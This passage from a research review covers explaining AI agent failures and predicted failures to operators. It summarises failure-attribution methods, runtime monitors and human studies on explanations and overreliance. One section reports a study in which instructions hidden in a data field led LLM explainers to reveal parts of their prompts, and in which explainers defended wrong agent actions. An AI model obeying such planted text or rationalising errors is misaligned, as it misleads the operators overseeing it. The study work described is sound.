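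Which step counts as the cause also depends on the purpose. In Who&When, the cause is the earliest decisive error, while Shah looks for the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the chance of failure. Earlier steps also show an effect in his replays, because restarting there means the agent redoes every later decision too. A developer may want the earliest error so they can repair it, but an operator watching a run needs to know the last point at which stopping it would help. Some failures have no single decisive step. When Shah built an artificial failure that required two bad steps, his method assigned them almost equal blame, 0.44 and 0.45.

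These methods all explain runs that have already failed. *AgentForesight* (2026) instead gives a verdict of "continue" or "alarm" after each step the team takes. *PrefixGuard* (2026) also warns during the run, and it summarises the agent's behaviour in a compact model that points to the actions and unmet conditions an operator should inspect. Monitoring a run is worthwhile only if it adds to what was known before the run began. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a predictor that used only fixed properties of coding tasks reached an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent had done anything. That is within the range reported for systems that monitor runs.

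### A language model as the explainer

A diagnosis still has to be put into words, and language models do this fluently. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested how such explanations go wrong. Their agent adjusts electricity generation using data on demand in Germany. It is an active inference agent, which means that it keeps an explicit estimate of the situation and chooses actions expected to keep that estimate accurate and bring about the outcomes it prefers. Every hour, a language model receives the agent's old and new estimates of demand, the latest reading, a forecast and the chosen action, and explains the action in one sentence. The researchers compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model as explainers and provoked three kinds of failure:

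| Failure | What the researchers did | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing false data | Added 600 MW to the demand readings for ten hours | Explanations that questioned the readings | 0 of 30 |
| Defending a wrong action | Asked why the agent had acted in the wrong direction | Explanations that justified the action | 16, 16 and 19 out of 20 |
| Obeying planted text | Hid instructions in the field that names the data source | Attacks that achieved their aim | Varied by model, but all three revealed parts of their prompts |

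In the test with false data, the agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. In one hour, GPT-4o explained that the agent had increased generation because demand was above the forecast. This was faithful to the agent and matched the false reading it had received, but actual demand was below the forecast. It's unclear how much the explainers could have noticed, since the agent's normal error was already about 400 MW. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and did not compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm.

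The rates of 80 to 95% for defending wrong actions apply to cases the researchers selected because the agent acted wrongly, so they are not error rates for explanations in general. The researchers counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's second choice would have gone the other way. They settled on this exact definition after the experiment, and their records don't show how they picked the 20 cases for each model. They also asked in the prompt why the agent chose the action, which invites a justification.

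A justification of a wrong action can be faithful, because an agent can have a reason for its mistake. But the explainers never saw the quantity the agent uses to rank its options, so they had to guess the reason. In one case, Claude said the agent cut generation because it expected lower demand, although the forecast in Claude's prompt was higher than current demand.

Raval and colleagues report that they tested no human operators. Their results describe only the explanatory text, and it is still unknown whether an operator under time pressure would believe it. They suggest that even a study with about ten people would help. They also propose several remedies, such as asking the explainer to judge the action instead of explaining it, but tested none.

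### When models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues got a more favourable result from models that explained their own answers. They applied their simulatability test to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11 to 37% of their errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by an outside model that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider can't get from the answer alone.

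But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to predict wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Larger models consistently gave more faithful explanations only among the smaller open models.

The two studies are compatible. Mayne and colleagues measured average benefit across ordinary cases, while Raval and colleagues created difficult ones and used older, outside models as explainers. They also measured different things. An explanation can score well on Mayne and colleagues' test by helping an observer predict that the grid agent will increase generation whenever the reading exceeds the forecast, even if the reading is false. An operator who wants to know whether the system will fail needs to predict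 both what it will do and whether that action will be right.

### Checking a written explanation

If a causal model lies behind an explanation, a program can check the text against it before the operator sees it:

1. Turn each claim into a named variable, a change to that variable and an expected effect.
2. Make the change in the causal model as an intervention.
3. Recalculate the risk and compare the result with the claim.
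4. Try the changes the text doesn't mention, to see whether any of them would alter the decision.

For the database agent, the program would accept advice to refresh a stale schema and reject advice to clear the log warning. A sentence such as "conditions are unfavourable" should fail because it names nothing that the program can change.

Without a small causal model, the only direct check is to change the named cause and run the agent again. Agents behave partly at random, so one rerun proves little. By the usual statistical standards, ten runs in each condition would normally be enough to detect a fall in risk from 90% to 20%, but detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 in each. Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools because repeating a real refund or database update would have real effects. *DCFA* avoids reruns by asking a language model whether an event would plausibly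 have happened after an imagined change. This costs less, but the result is one language model's estimate of another system's behavior and can't replace an intervention.

The grid agent would have been easy to check in this way. The researchers could have lowered the forecast or the reading and run the agent's planner again to see whether it still chose the same action. This would have exposed invented reasons but not the false readings, because the agent did respond to those readings. An operator would therefore also need an independent measurement of demand.

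### Free text or fixed templates

Explanations built from a template need less checking than ones written by a language model. An engineer might write, "The risk of failure is [number] because [cause]. [Remedy] would reduce it to [number]," and have a program fill in the blanks from the causal model. With three causes and three remedies, there are only nine possible explanations, ignoring the numbers, and the engineer can read and test them all in advance. A language model may word each explanation differently, so each one needs its own check.

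A template also resists planted text if its gaps accept only approved words and numbers. Raval and colleagues suggest a similar restriction on the data that reaches a language model. But a template can repeat false readings just as free text can, and one that begins "The agent chose this action because" will give a justification for every wrong action. Templates also need wording for cases such as when two remedies are equally good or none is good enough.

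Free text can answer questions the engineer did not foresee and adapt to what the operator already knows. Neither Raval and colleagues nor Mayne and colleagues compared free text with templates, so its advantage in practice is unmeasured. A system can combine the two. The causal model would supply the cause, the remedy and the numbers, and a language model would write a sentence around them. A program would then check that the sentence had not changed them or added another cause. If the sentence failed the check, the operator would see the template instead.

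## Experiments with people: finding the cause and the remedy

Researchers have tested explanations by asking people to predict what a system will do next, say why a robot failed, or help fix the problem. In some experiments, a program generated the explanations from a causal model. In the others, the explanations only named a cause that the researchers or the robot had already established.

### Predicting an agent's next move

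*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explained the moves of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the opponent's base. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success.

Their causal model, which they call an action influence model, is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to one of the agent's actions. For example, the numbers of barracks and supply depots affect the number of soldiers, but only when the agent trains soldiers. A variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each of them. The method works like this:

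1. The researchers draw the graph by hand, from the agent's actions to its goals, which are to destroy enemy units and buildings.
2. While the agent is learning to play, a program estimates the equations from records of its games.
3. To answer "Why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the goals. It reports the action's immediate effect and the last step before the goals, and omits whatever lies between.
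4. To answer "Why not that action?", the program works out the conditions under which the other action would have been the better choice, and reports what differs.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three. The reader sees neither number, only the explanation that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

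Madumal and colleagues divided 120 online workers into four groups of 30. Each person watched five short clips of the agent playing and could ask why it took or didn't take an action. The answers came with the relevant part of the graph. To test simulatability, the participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one.

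| What people received | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
| Sentences saying which variable the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal explanations, with the agent's detailed actions added to the graph | 10.20 |
| Causal explanations, with the simpler graph | 10.90 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. If only correct predictions count, people given the simpler causal explanations got 68% right, and people who saw only clips got 53%. The group with simpler explanations did significantly better than either group without a causal model. The group with detailed causal explanations did not, but it also didn't do significantly worse than the group with simpler ones. Groups of 30 are too small to show whether the extra detail did any harm.

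The sentences about a single variable also told people what an action would achieve, but they didn't connect that effect to the agent's goals or answer "why not" questions. The causal explanations did both, so either feature could explain their advantage. People also saw the method only in StarCraft II, where it worked best. The causal model predicted 95% of the agent's actions there, but only about 57% in a simulation of a two-legged walker, where explanations based on it would often have been wrong about the agent.

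Better predictions did not bring significantly higher trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player. In the second case the result would be good, because an explanation that helps people understand a mediocre agent shouldn't make them trust it more.

Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, got the opposite result. They used a causal model to explain an image classifier's output to 22 people doing a pedestrian-detection task. Trust and acceptance rose, but people became no better at predicting the classifier's output. A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. If there was none, this is the worse outcome for an operator, who would rely more on the classifier without being better able to tell when it was likely to be wrong.

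### Explaining what an action makes possible

The same team asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned something the agent would do later, for example that it wanted barracks to train soldiers. The follow-up study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), therefore added the "distal action", the later action that the current one makes possible. A neural network predicts this later action from the agent's recent moves.

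The original method explains why an action is good in the game but not why the agent chose it. They corrected this by training a decision tree to imitate the agent's choices and taking the reasons from the tree, keeping only those that also appeared in the causal chain. A typical explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers, so it trains more, which makes an attack possible.

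Ninety people each saw three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to put up a series of buildings with the agent, and they answered what they themselves should do next to help.

| Scenario | Correct with no explanation | Correct with causal explanations | Correct with the later action added |
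|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an opponent | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they clearly beat the original causal explanations only in the joint task. The evidence for the original explanations is weaker here than in the first study. The original explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only in a test that treated each person's four answers as unrelated. In a test that compared people's scores, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance.

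The joint task is the closest to an operator's work, because people had to choose their own actions. Knowing what the agent was preparing to do plausibly helped them choose. But the new explanations also drew their reasons from the decision tree and could include a target number, such as the 18 soldiers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Experts with a causal graph

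*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removed the need to draw the graph by hand. Experts still chose the variables, which for a simple strategy game were the numbers of each type of unit on each side. For each pair of variables, a program used recorded games to estimate how a change in one would affect the other with the rest held fixed. It drew an arrow if it was reasonably sure that the effect wasn't zero. The arrows represent causes only if the chosen variables include every common cause. Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a stand-in for the agent's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning.

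Eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years predicted what would happen a few steps after a given point in a game, once with the causal graph for that point and once without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier stages of the game and see scores for how much each feature had contributed to the agent's decision. All eight predictions made with the graph were correct, compared with four of the eight made without it.

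Four experts were right only with the graph, and none were right only without it. If the graph had made no difference, all four would still have differed in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An expert could answer it by following an arrow in the graph, without understanding the agent's strategy. An operator with a correct graph could do the same.

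The experts rated their trust in the graph's account of the agent between 4 and 4.75 out of 5, but there were no ratings from the other condition for comparison. One expert was confused by a loop in which heavy units reduced the number of ranged units and ranged units reduced the number of heavy ones. With the experimenter's help, the expert understood it as a trade-off, since building one kind leaves less for the other. The loop's two arrows disappeared from the overall graph when the researchers required stronger evidence, so they were among its less certain parts. Another expert thought that beginners could quickly learn to use the graphs, but the study included none.

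### Naming the cause of a robot's failure

An operator often needs to know why a robot has stopped and what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied both questions with a simulated robot meant to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They used a fault tree to list six causes of failure, such as an object that was hidden or out of reach, and matched each cause with one remedy. The researchers knew the cause of each failure and wrote the explanations themselves, rather than computing them from a causal model.

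They compared five conditions, with 13 to 15 people in each:

| Condition | What people read when an object was hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and context | The same, plus the reason: something is blocking its view |
| Failed action and history | The robot scanned the objects in front of it but couldn't find the right one |
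| Failed action, context and history | The robot scanned the objects but couldn't find the right one because something is blocking its view |

The 70 participants first diagnosed six failures without help, which gave each person a baseline. They then diagnosed twelve more with the explanations for their group. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and the remedy. The explanations never stated the remedy.

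People identified causes significantly better with explanations that included context than with no explanation, and also better than with explanations that named only the failed action. For identifying remedies, explanations with context were significantly better than no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over naming only the failed action. One reason may be that people can sometimes guess a remedy without knowing the exact cause.

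The evidence for adding history is weaker. Explanations that included the last successful action did better than no explanation on both measures, but they also included the failed action and, for half of these people, the context. So the results don't show that someone who already knows the object is hidden also needs to know that the robot finished scanning.

Explanations helped most clearly with failures that people couldn't see for themselves, such as a fault in the robot's software. For these failures, the full explanations made people significantly better at identifying both the cause and the remedy. When the cause was visible, these explanations made people significantly better only at identifying the cause.

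### Explanations written by a neural network

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full explanations from the robot's measurements, such as its distance from the object and which action had failed. The network learned from 60 simulated runs in the kitchen, each labelled with the right sentence. In a simulated office, its sentences matched the intended ones exactly 82% of the time. Some errors pointed to the wrong remedy, such as when it confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others.

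In a second experiment, 41 people in three groups of 12 to 15 received the network's explanations, the researchers' own, or none. People given either kind of explanation identified causes significantly better than those given none. For remedies, only the researchers' explanations were significantly better than none, though the network's came close to significance. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect.

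That doesn't mean they were equally good, because the experiment could detect only a large difference with groups this small. The 82% is an average over ten trained versions of the network, whereas participants read sentences from the best one. The researchers chose that version for its performance on the same 12 office simulations they then showed to participants. It may have made few errors on those simulations, in which case the experiment hardly tested what happens when an explanation is wrong.

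### Explanations before and after a failure

All these robot explanations came after the failure. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given after a failure with warnings given before it. The robot had to fetch a screw and put it in a parts tray while an experimenter interfered, for example by moving the screw bin. The results cover 186 online participants who watched videos of the robot and passed the attention checks.

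The robot's behaviour followed a tree of goals and steps. The researchers produced the warnings by adding checks for conditions that the steps relied on, such as the caddy being within reach. When a check failed, the robot reported which condition didn't hold and what it would therefore be unable to do. The warning named a cause, but no causal model estimated the risk of failure or the effect of a remedy.

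Each person saw three videos, each with a different kind of message and a different kind of failure. After each video, they chose the cause of the failure from a list.

| Failure | Correct with "I could not complete my task" | Correct with an explanation after the failure | Correct with an explanation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
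| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The advance explanations did significantly better than the later ones in all three cases. But the two kinds differed in content as well as timing. The later explanation gave only the goal and the failed step, roughly "I could not pick up a screw because I could not detect one". The advance explanation gave the condition behind the failure. Separating the two effects would take four kinds of message:

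| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names only the failed step | Not tested | Tested |
| Names the condition behind it | Tested | Not tested |

Content probably accounts for much of the difference. When the bin was empty, 52% of people who read the later explanation concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to detect them. The message was true, but it suggested a problem with the camera when someone needed to fill the bin. The same message would presumably have misled people in the same way if it had come earlier. The results from Das and colleagues also suggest that content matters, since adding the context helped people find the cause even though every explanation came after the failure.

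People did notice the timing. When the robot had warned them in advance, they agreed less often that it should have spoken sooner. But when asked whether the robot had spoken at an appropriate time, they rated the later explanation above the bare statement of failure (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7), although both came at the same moment. People seem to judge a message's timing more kindly when the message is more informative.

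The main benefit of an early warning is the chance to act, but people watching a video couldn't act and weren't asked to choose a remedy. Every video contained a failure and the warnings were correct, so the study could not show whether people would recognise a false alarm. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend advance explanations partly because people rated the robot as more trustworthy when it gave them (4.47 out of 7, against 4.08 for later explanations and 3.66 for the bare statement). Since the warnings were never wrong, these ratings don't show that people trusted the robot only when they should.

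People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood. Across the three failures, 39% of answers were correct after the bare statement, with an average confidence of 5.2 out of 7. These figures were 45% and 5.7 after the later explanation, and 73% and 6.0 after the advance explanation. Compared with the bare statement, the later explanation raised confidence by half a point but the share of correct answers by only about six percentage points. An operator who reads a later explanation may therefore feel sure of the cause and still apply the wrong remedy.

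Advance warnings also have a drawback that some participants pointed out. A robot that reports every problem immediately has no time to solve it without help, and one participant thought it reasonable for the robot to try first. How long it should try depends on how soon a person would have to step in.

### Correcting a robot by showing it what to do

The experiment closest to real intervention had people retrain a robot arm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied robots that learn from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. The robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. A person who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't infer from this whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

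The method looks for any goal on which the demonstrations vary more than they would if the person were pursuing it. The robot then names the goal it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. The diagnosis is statistical and doesn't use a causal model.

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions with a real arm. The robot either only asked for more demonstrations, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the goal it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks per version. The researchers measured how much the robot's learned behaviour improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst available movement to the best. Naming the goal led to an average improvement of 0.021. The behaviour got slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned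 (−0.016).

The differences are small but statistically clear. Participants already knew all four goals, and the researchers reminded them before each version, so the only new information in the message was where to direct their attention, which they apparently couldn't work out by watching the robot.

Part of the gain may be due to the learning program. After naming a goal, it gave the new demonstrations extra weight for that goal and relied on the earlier ones for the other goals. Merker and colleagues report only the combined effect of the explanation and this weighting. They also had the robot always name the right goal instead of diagnosing the problem itself. Naming the wrong goal could have directed people's attention away from the real problem.

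### Which parts helped, and whom

The best evidence supports naming the condition that has to change, such as an empty bin or a hidden object, and not just the step that failed. The participants in these experiments were online workers, most with little experience of robots. The evidence that causal chains help people predict an agent comes from similar workers, few of whom knew the game well. Adding the agent's later action to the explanation helped them in a joint task, but there is no sign that more detail about its individual actions did. This fits Love's finding that a robot's explanations stopped helping when they got longer.

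None of the explanations included the probability of failure or how much a remedy would reduce it, so these experiments don't show whether people would make good use of a message such as "Refreshing the schema lowers the risk from 90% to 20%". They also didn't test the causal models that robots learn from their own failures. A sentence such as "The cube was too far to the right" describes the same kind of condition as the explanations that helped, so it would probably help too. Researchers could find out by showing people failed stacks, with and without the sentence, and asking them where to put the next cube.

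The results may not carry over to operators who know their system well. Das and colleagues wanted to study novices, so they excluded ten people who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. Operators like these may gain nothing from hearing that an object is hidden, and may instead want to know how sure the robot is or what it has already tried.

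## Experiments with people: shortened explanations, wrong explanations and false alarms

In the experiments on causes and remedies, nearly all the explanations were true and no warning was a false alarm. Operators will also get messages that omit important facts or are wrong, and warnings about runs that would have succeeded. Other experiments have put people in these situations.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

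In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tried to vary omissions and false simplifications separately. They call an explanation complete if it covers the whole system, and sound if everything in it is true of the system. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to songs that a music recommender had picked for them. After each song, they said why they thought the recommender had chosen it.

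The recommender took artists from the playlists of listeners with similar tastes. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations showed some of these trees, and the least sound gave a single feature as the only reason. To measure understanding, the researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender and subtracted the number of incorrect ones.

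| Explanation | Reason given for each song | Other information | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Some of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, an overview of the process | Three of the four highest scores |
| Unsound but complete | One feature | The same | Second-highest average |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the program's certainty | Mostly among the lowest |
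| Sound but incomplete | Some of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overload people. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. The design makes that hard to establish, because the only group with unsound explanations also had complete ones. It is fairer to compare groups that differ in one respect. People whose explanations were both sound and complete did better than those whose explanations were complete but unsound, and they outperformed those with sound but incomplete explanations by a wider margin. Both properties therefore seem to have helped, but each group had only four or five people and the researchers ran no significance tests.

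People who saw the real trees, which were the soundest explanations, expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about 7 times each, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. But the one-feature explanations led to the three lowest ratings of trust. One person couldn't understand why the reason was always loudness and never energy. People in this group rated their explanations as incomplete as well as inaccurate, so they sensed a problem but couldn't tell what it was. They had also seen up to eight explanations, which gave them a chance to notice the pattern that an operator reading a single alarm wouldn't have.

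Every group had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but all 17 participants assumed at some point that it also used other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, ran a similar comparison with 21 professionals who worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles and were much closer to operators. The participants watched videos in which someone asks, for instance, why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, then rated from 1 to 7 how much the answers had improved their understanding.

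| Answer | Example | How vehicles work | What this vehicle was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It is getting a GPS position before a survey, to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 m | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS position before a survey, to improve the data | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several brief reasons | It is getting a GPS position or moving to its safe depth | 5.57 | 6.14 |

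The brief reasons got significantly higher ratings than either of the other versions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe these answers as low in soundness, although the earlier study found that sound explanations helped. The two studies are compatible if experts can do without familiar detail but nobody benefits from a false simplification. The answer "it is getting a GPS position" is true and omits the purpose, which a professional probably knows, whereas the one-feature explanation of a song misrepresented how the program had chosen it. However, the professionals rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it.

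Omitting alternative causes may be riskier than omitting detail. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. People who had read only one reason then saw the system replace it with another. The researchers suggest that this may be why they trusted the vehicle least, though the difference in trust was not significant. An operator who reads "because the schema is stale" when that is only probable, and then finds that the schema is not stale, may take the next message less seriously.

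### Explanations of Bayesian networks

Methods for explaining Bayesian networks often rest on untested assumptions, such as that a shorter causal chain makes a better explanation (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*). Much of the existing evidence is people's opinions of the explanations.

In an earlier survey, *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide and four explanations of it. Thirteen people could draw no conclusion from an explanation with three levels of increasing detail, and several complained about the levels. An explanation built around stories of what might have happened left people with the fewest doubts, but the network came from a paper that had introduced this method. Eight people voted the computer-generated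 sentences the most confusing, and some found them unnatural or too long. Eleven said the network itself gave them the most insight.

People have responded better to more recent explanations. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) reports a study in which 25 people, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks, compared several methods without knowing which was new. They rated the new one, which presents the reasoning as arguments from the evidence, as more useful than an existing method. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), explanations that put the main paths from evidence to conclusion into words significantly raised ratings of understanding and trust. But people had often considered the predictions justified before they saw any explanation. An operator who did the same would accept a bad prediction without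 seeing an explanation, so high ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps people judge predictions.

A more demanding test is to have people use the explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) did this for Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for good settings, not a kind of Bayesian network. Participants did a task using a visual explanation, a set of rules or ordinary sentences. As the title indicates, having an explanation helped, but its format made no difference. Each group also did the task without an explanation, so if that round came first, practice could account for some of the improvement.

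### Revealing detail in steps

The least successful explanation in the homicide survey had levels, which seems to count against layered explanations, but *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* had a better result with them. In this 2026 experiment, 32 people read about the data behind a tool that recommends property and then wrote a critique of the tool. They got either a summary or a detailed explanation, either all at once or in steps.

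Detail revealed in steps led to the best critiques, and people found it about as easy to process as a summary. The same detail shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. People still preferred the summaries, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen a version that led to worse critiques than detail revealed in steps.

The two studies may differ because readers in the homicide survey had to work out what each level meant before they could use the layers, while those in the property experiment only had to keep reading. One participant in the property experiment liked being able to go at their own pace. Each version had an average of eight people, so the result needs replication, preferably with readers who have other alarms to deal with.

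### When a clear model hides its mistakes

An operator could also see the whole model, if it is small enough. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how small that is with 1,000 people. Participants worked out a model's prediction by hand, or how the prediction would change if an input changed. They made more mistakes as the number of calculation steps grew, even though researchers usually consider the models in the study interpretable.

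People who can follow a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people and published their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always predicted the same price.

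The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented as a test.

As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors about prices.

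A second experiment, with prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same results. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some people also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among people who saw it, there was no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

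Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. If so, simulatability and appropriate reliance require different information. People need to know how the model works to predict what it will do, but to notice a mistake they need to look at the case and see what the model has left out.

For a failure prediction, the equivalent message would be a note that this run is unlike the runs used to estimate the model's probabilities. The robot system by Vasantakumaar and colleagues gives a similar note when every value lies outside its training data. The researchers in the apartment experiment already knew which case was odd, but a program has to detect odd cases itself, and it can miss a condition that nobody has recorded.

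### Believable explanations of wrong predictions

The formula accurately described how the model reached a bad price, so even a faithful explanation can make people too ready to accept a prediction. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People answered law-school admission questions or judged whether reviews were positive, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Seeing the system's answers improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

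The harm this does depends on how often the system's warnings are correct. Suppose an explanation leads an operator to act on 20 warnings they would otherwise have ignored, whether or not the warnings are correct. The operator would be right to act on 18 of them if 90% of warnings are correct, but on only about three if 16% are.

An explanation can also raise people's trust without improving their understanding. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, people watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. Adding the mission's history to an explanation raised their trust and their confidence that they understood the robot, but it helped them keep an accurate picture of the robot only in some cases.

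An explanation may also contradict itself. In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) had 74 people watch a robot fail at household tasks. The robot then explained the failure in speech, with an image of what it had detected and a written plan. In one version, all three agreed. In another, the image was unrelated to the spoken reason, so people couldn't use it to check what the robot said. In the third, parts of the explanation conflicted. For example, the robot said it couldn't find the television, but the image showed it had detected one.

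The version of the explanation people saw affected whether they judged it correct and whether they judged it sufficient. Pramanick and colleagues attribute the difference in perceived correctness mainly to the contradictory version. Their analysis is preliminary, and the figures they give for the separate versions are too small to add up to their overall result. They report whether people believed the explanation but not whether people found the real cause.

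If the finding holds, a second source of information can help people catch a false explanation. With only a spoken sentence, they would have had nothing to compare it with. The image helps only if it comes from the robot's observations. If a language model wrote the sentence and then produced an image from it, the two would agree even when both were wrong.

### The effort of checking

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations sometimes reduce it (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023), although the results of Bansal and colleagues might suggest that explanations make it worse. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation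 made the answer easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In simplified form, checking a prediction is worthwhile if

q × b > c

where q is the chance that the prediction is wrong, b is what catching the mistake would save, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation helps people catch mistakes if it lowers c. A route drawn through a difficult maze does this, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a review do it much less, since the reader still has to read the review and make a judgement.

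The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose half of all warnings are false and stopping a good run wastes 15 minutes. Checking a warning then saves an average of 7.5 minutes, before subtracting the time the check takes. An operator who needs 20 minutes to read a long log would do better not to check. If the explanation is that the schema is stale and the operator can look up its version in one minute, the check is worth making.

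Anyone can verify a maze solution by following the route to the exit, but checking the explanation for a failure prediction doesn't show that the run will fail. An operator might confirm that the schema is stale, as the explanation says, but in the database model a short task with a stale schema still succeeds half the time.

### When five warnings in six are false

Warnings about rare failures are often false even when the predictor is good. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and a program warns about 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Out of 1,000 runs:

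| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Run would succeed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16%, are right. The program is still informative, since the chance of failure is 2% overall, 16% after a warning and about 0.2% without one. But an operator who hears that the program "detects 90% of failures" may think that nine warnings in ten are right.

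Psychologists call this mistake neglecting the base rate, which here is the 2% of runs that fail. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, reports an experiment in which most people who judged a probability without help made this mistake. Among people who read an explanation of the calculation, noticeably more answers fell in the range that contained the correct one. The paper treats this result as preliminary evidence. Including "about one in six of these warnings is right" in the message could make the calculation unnecessary.

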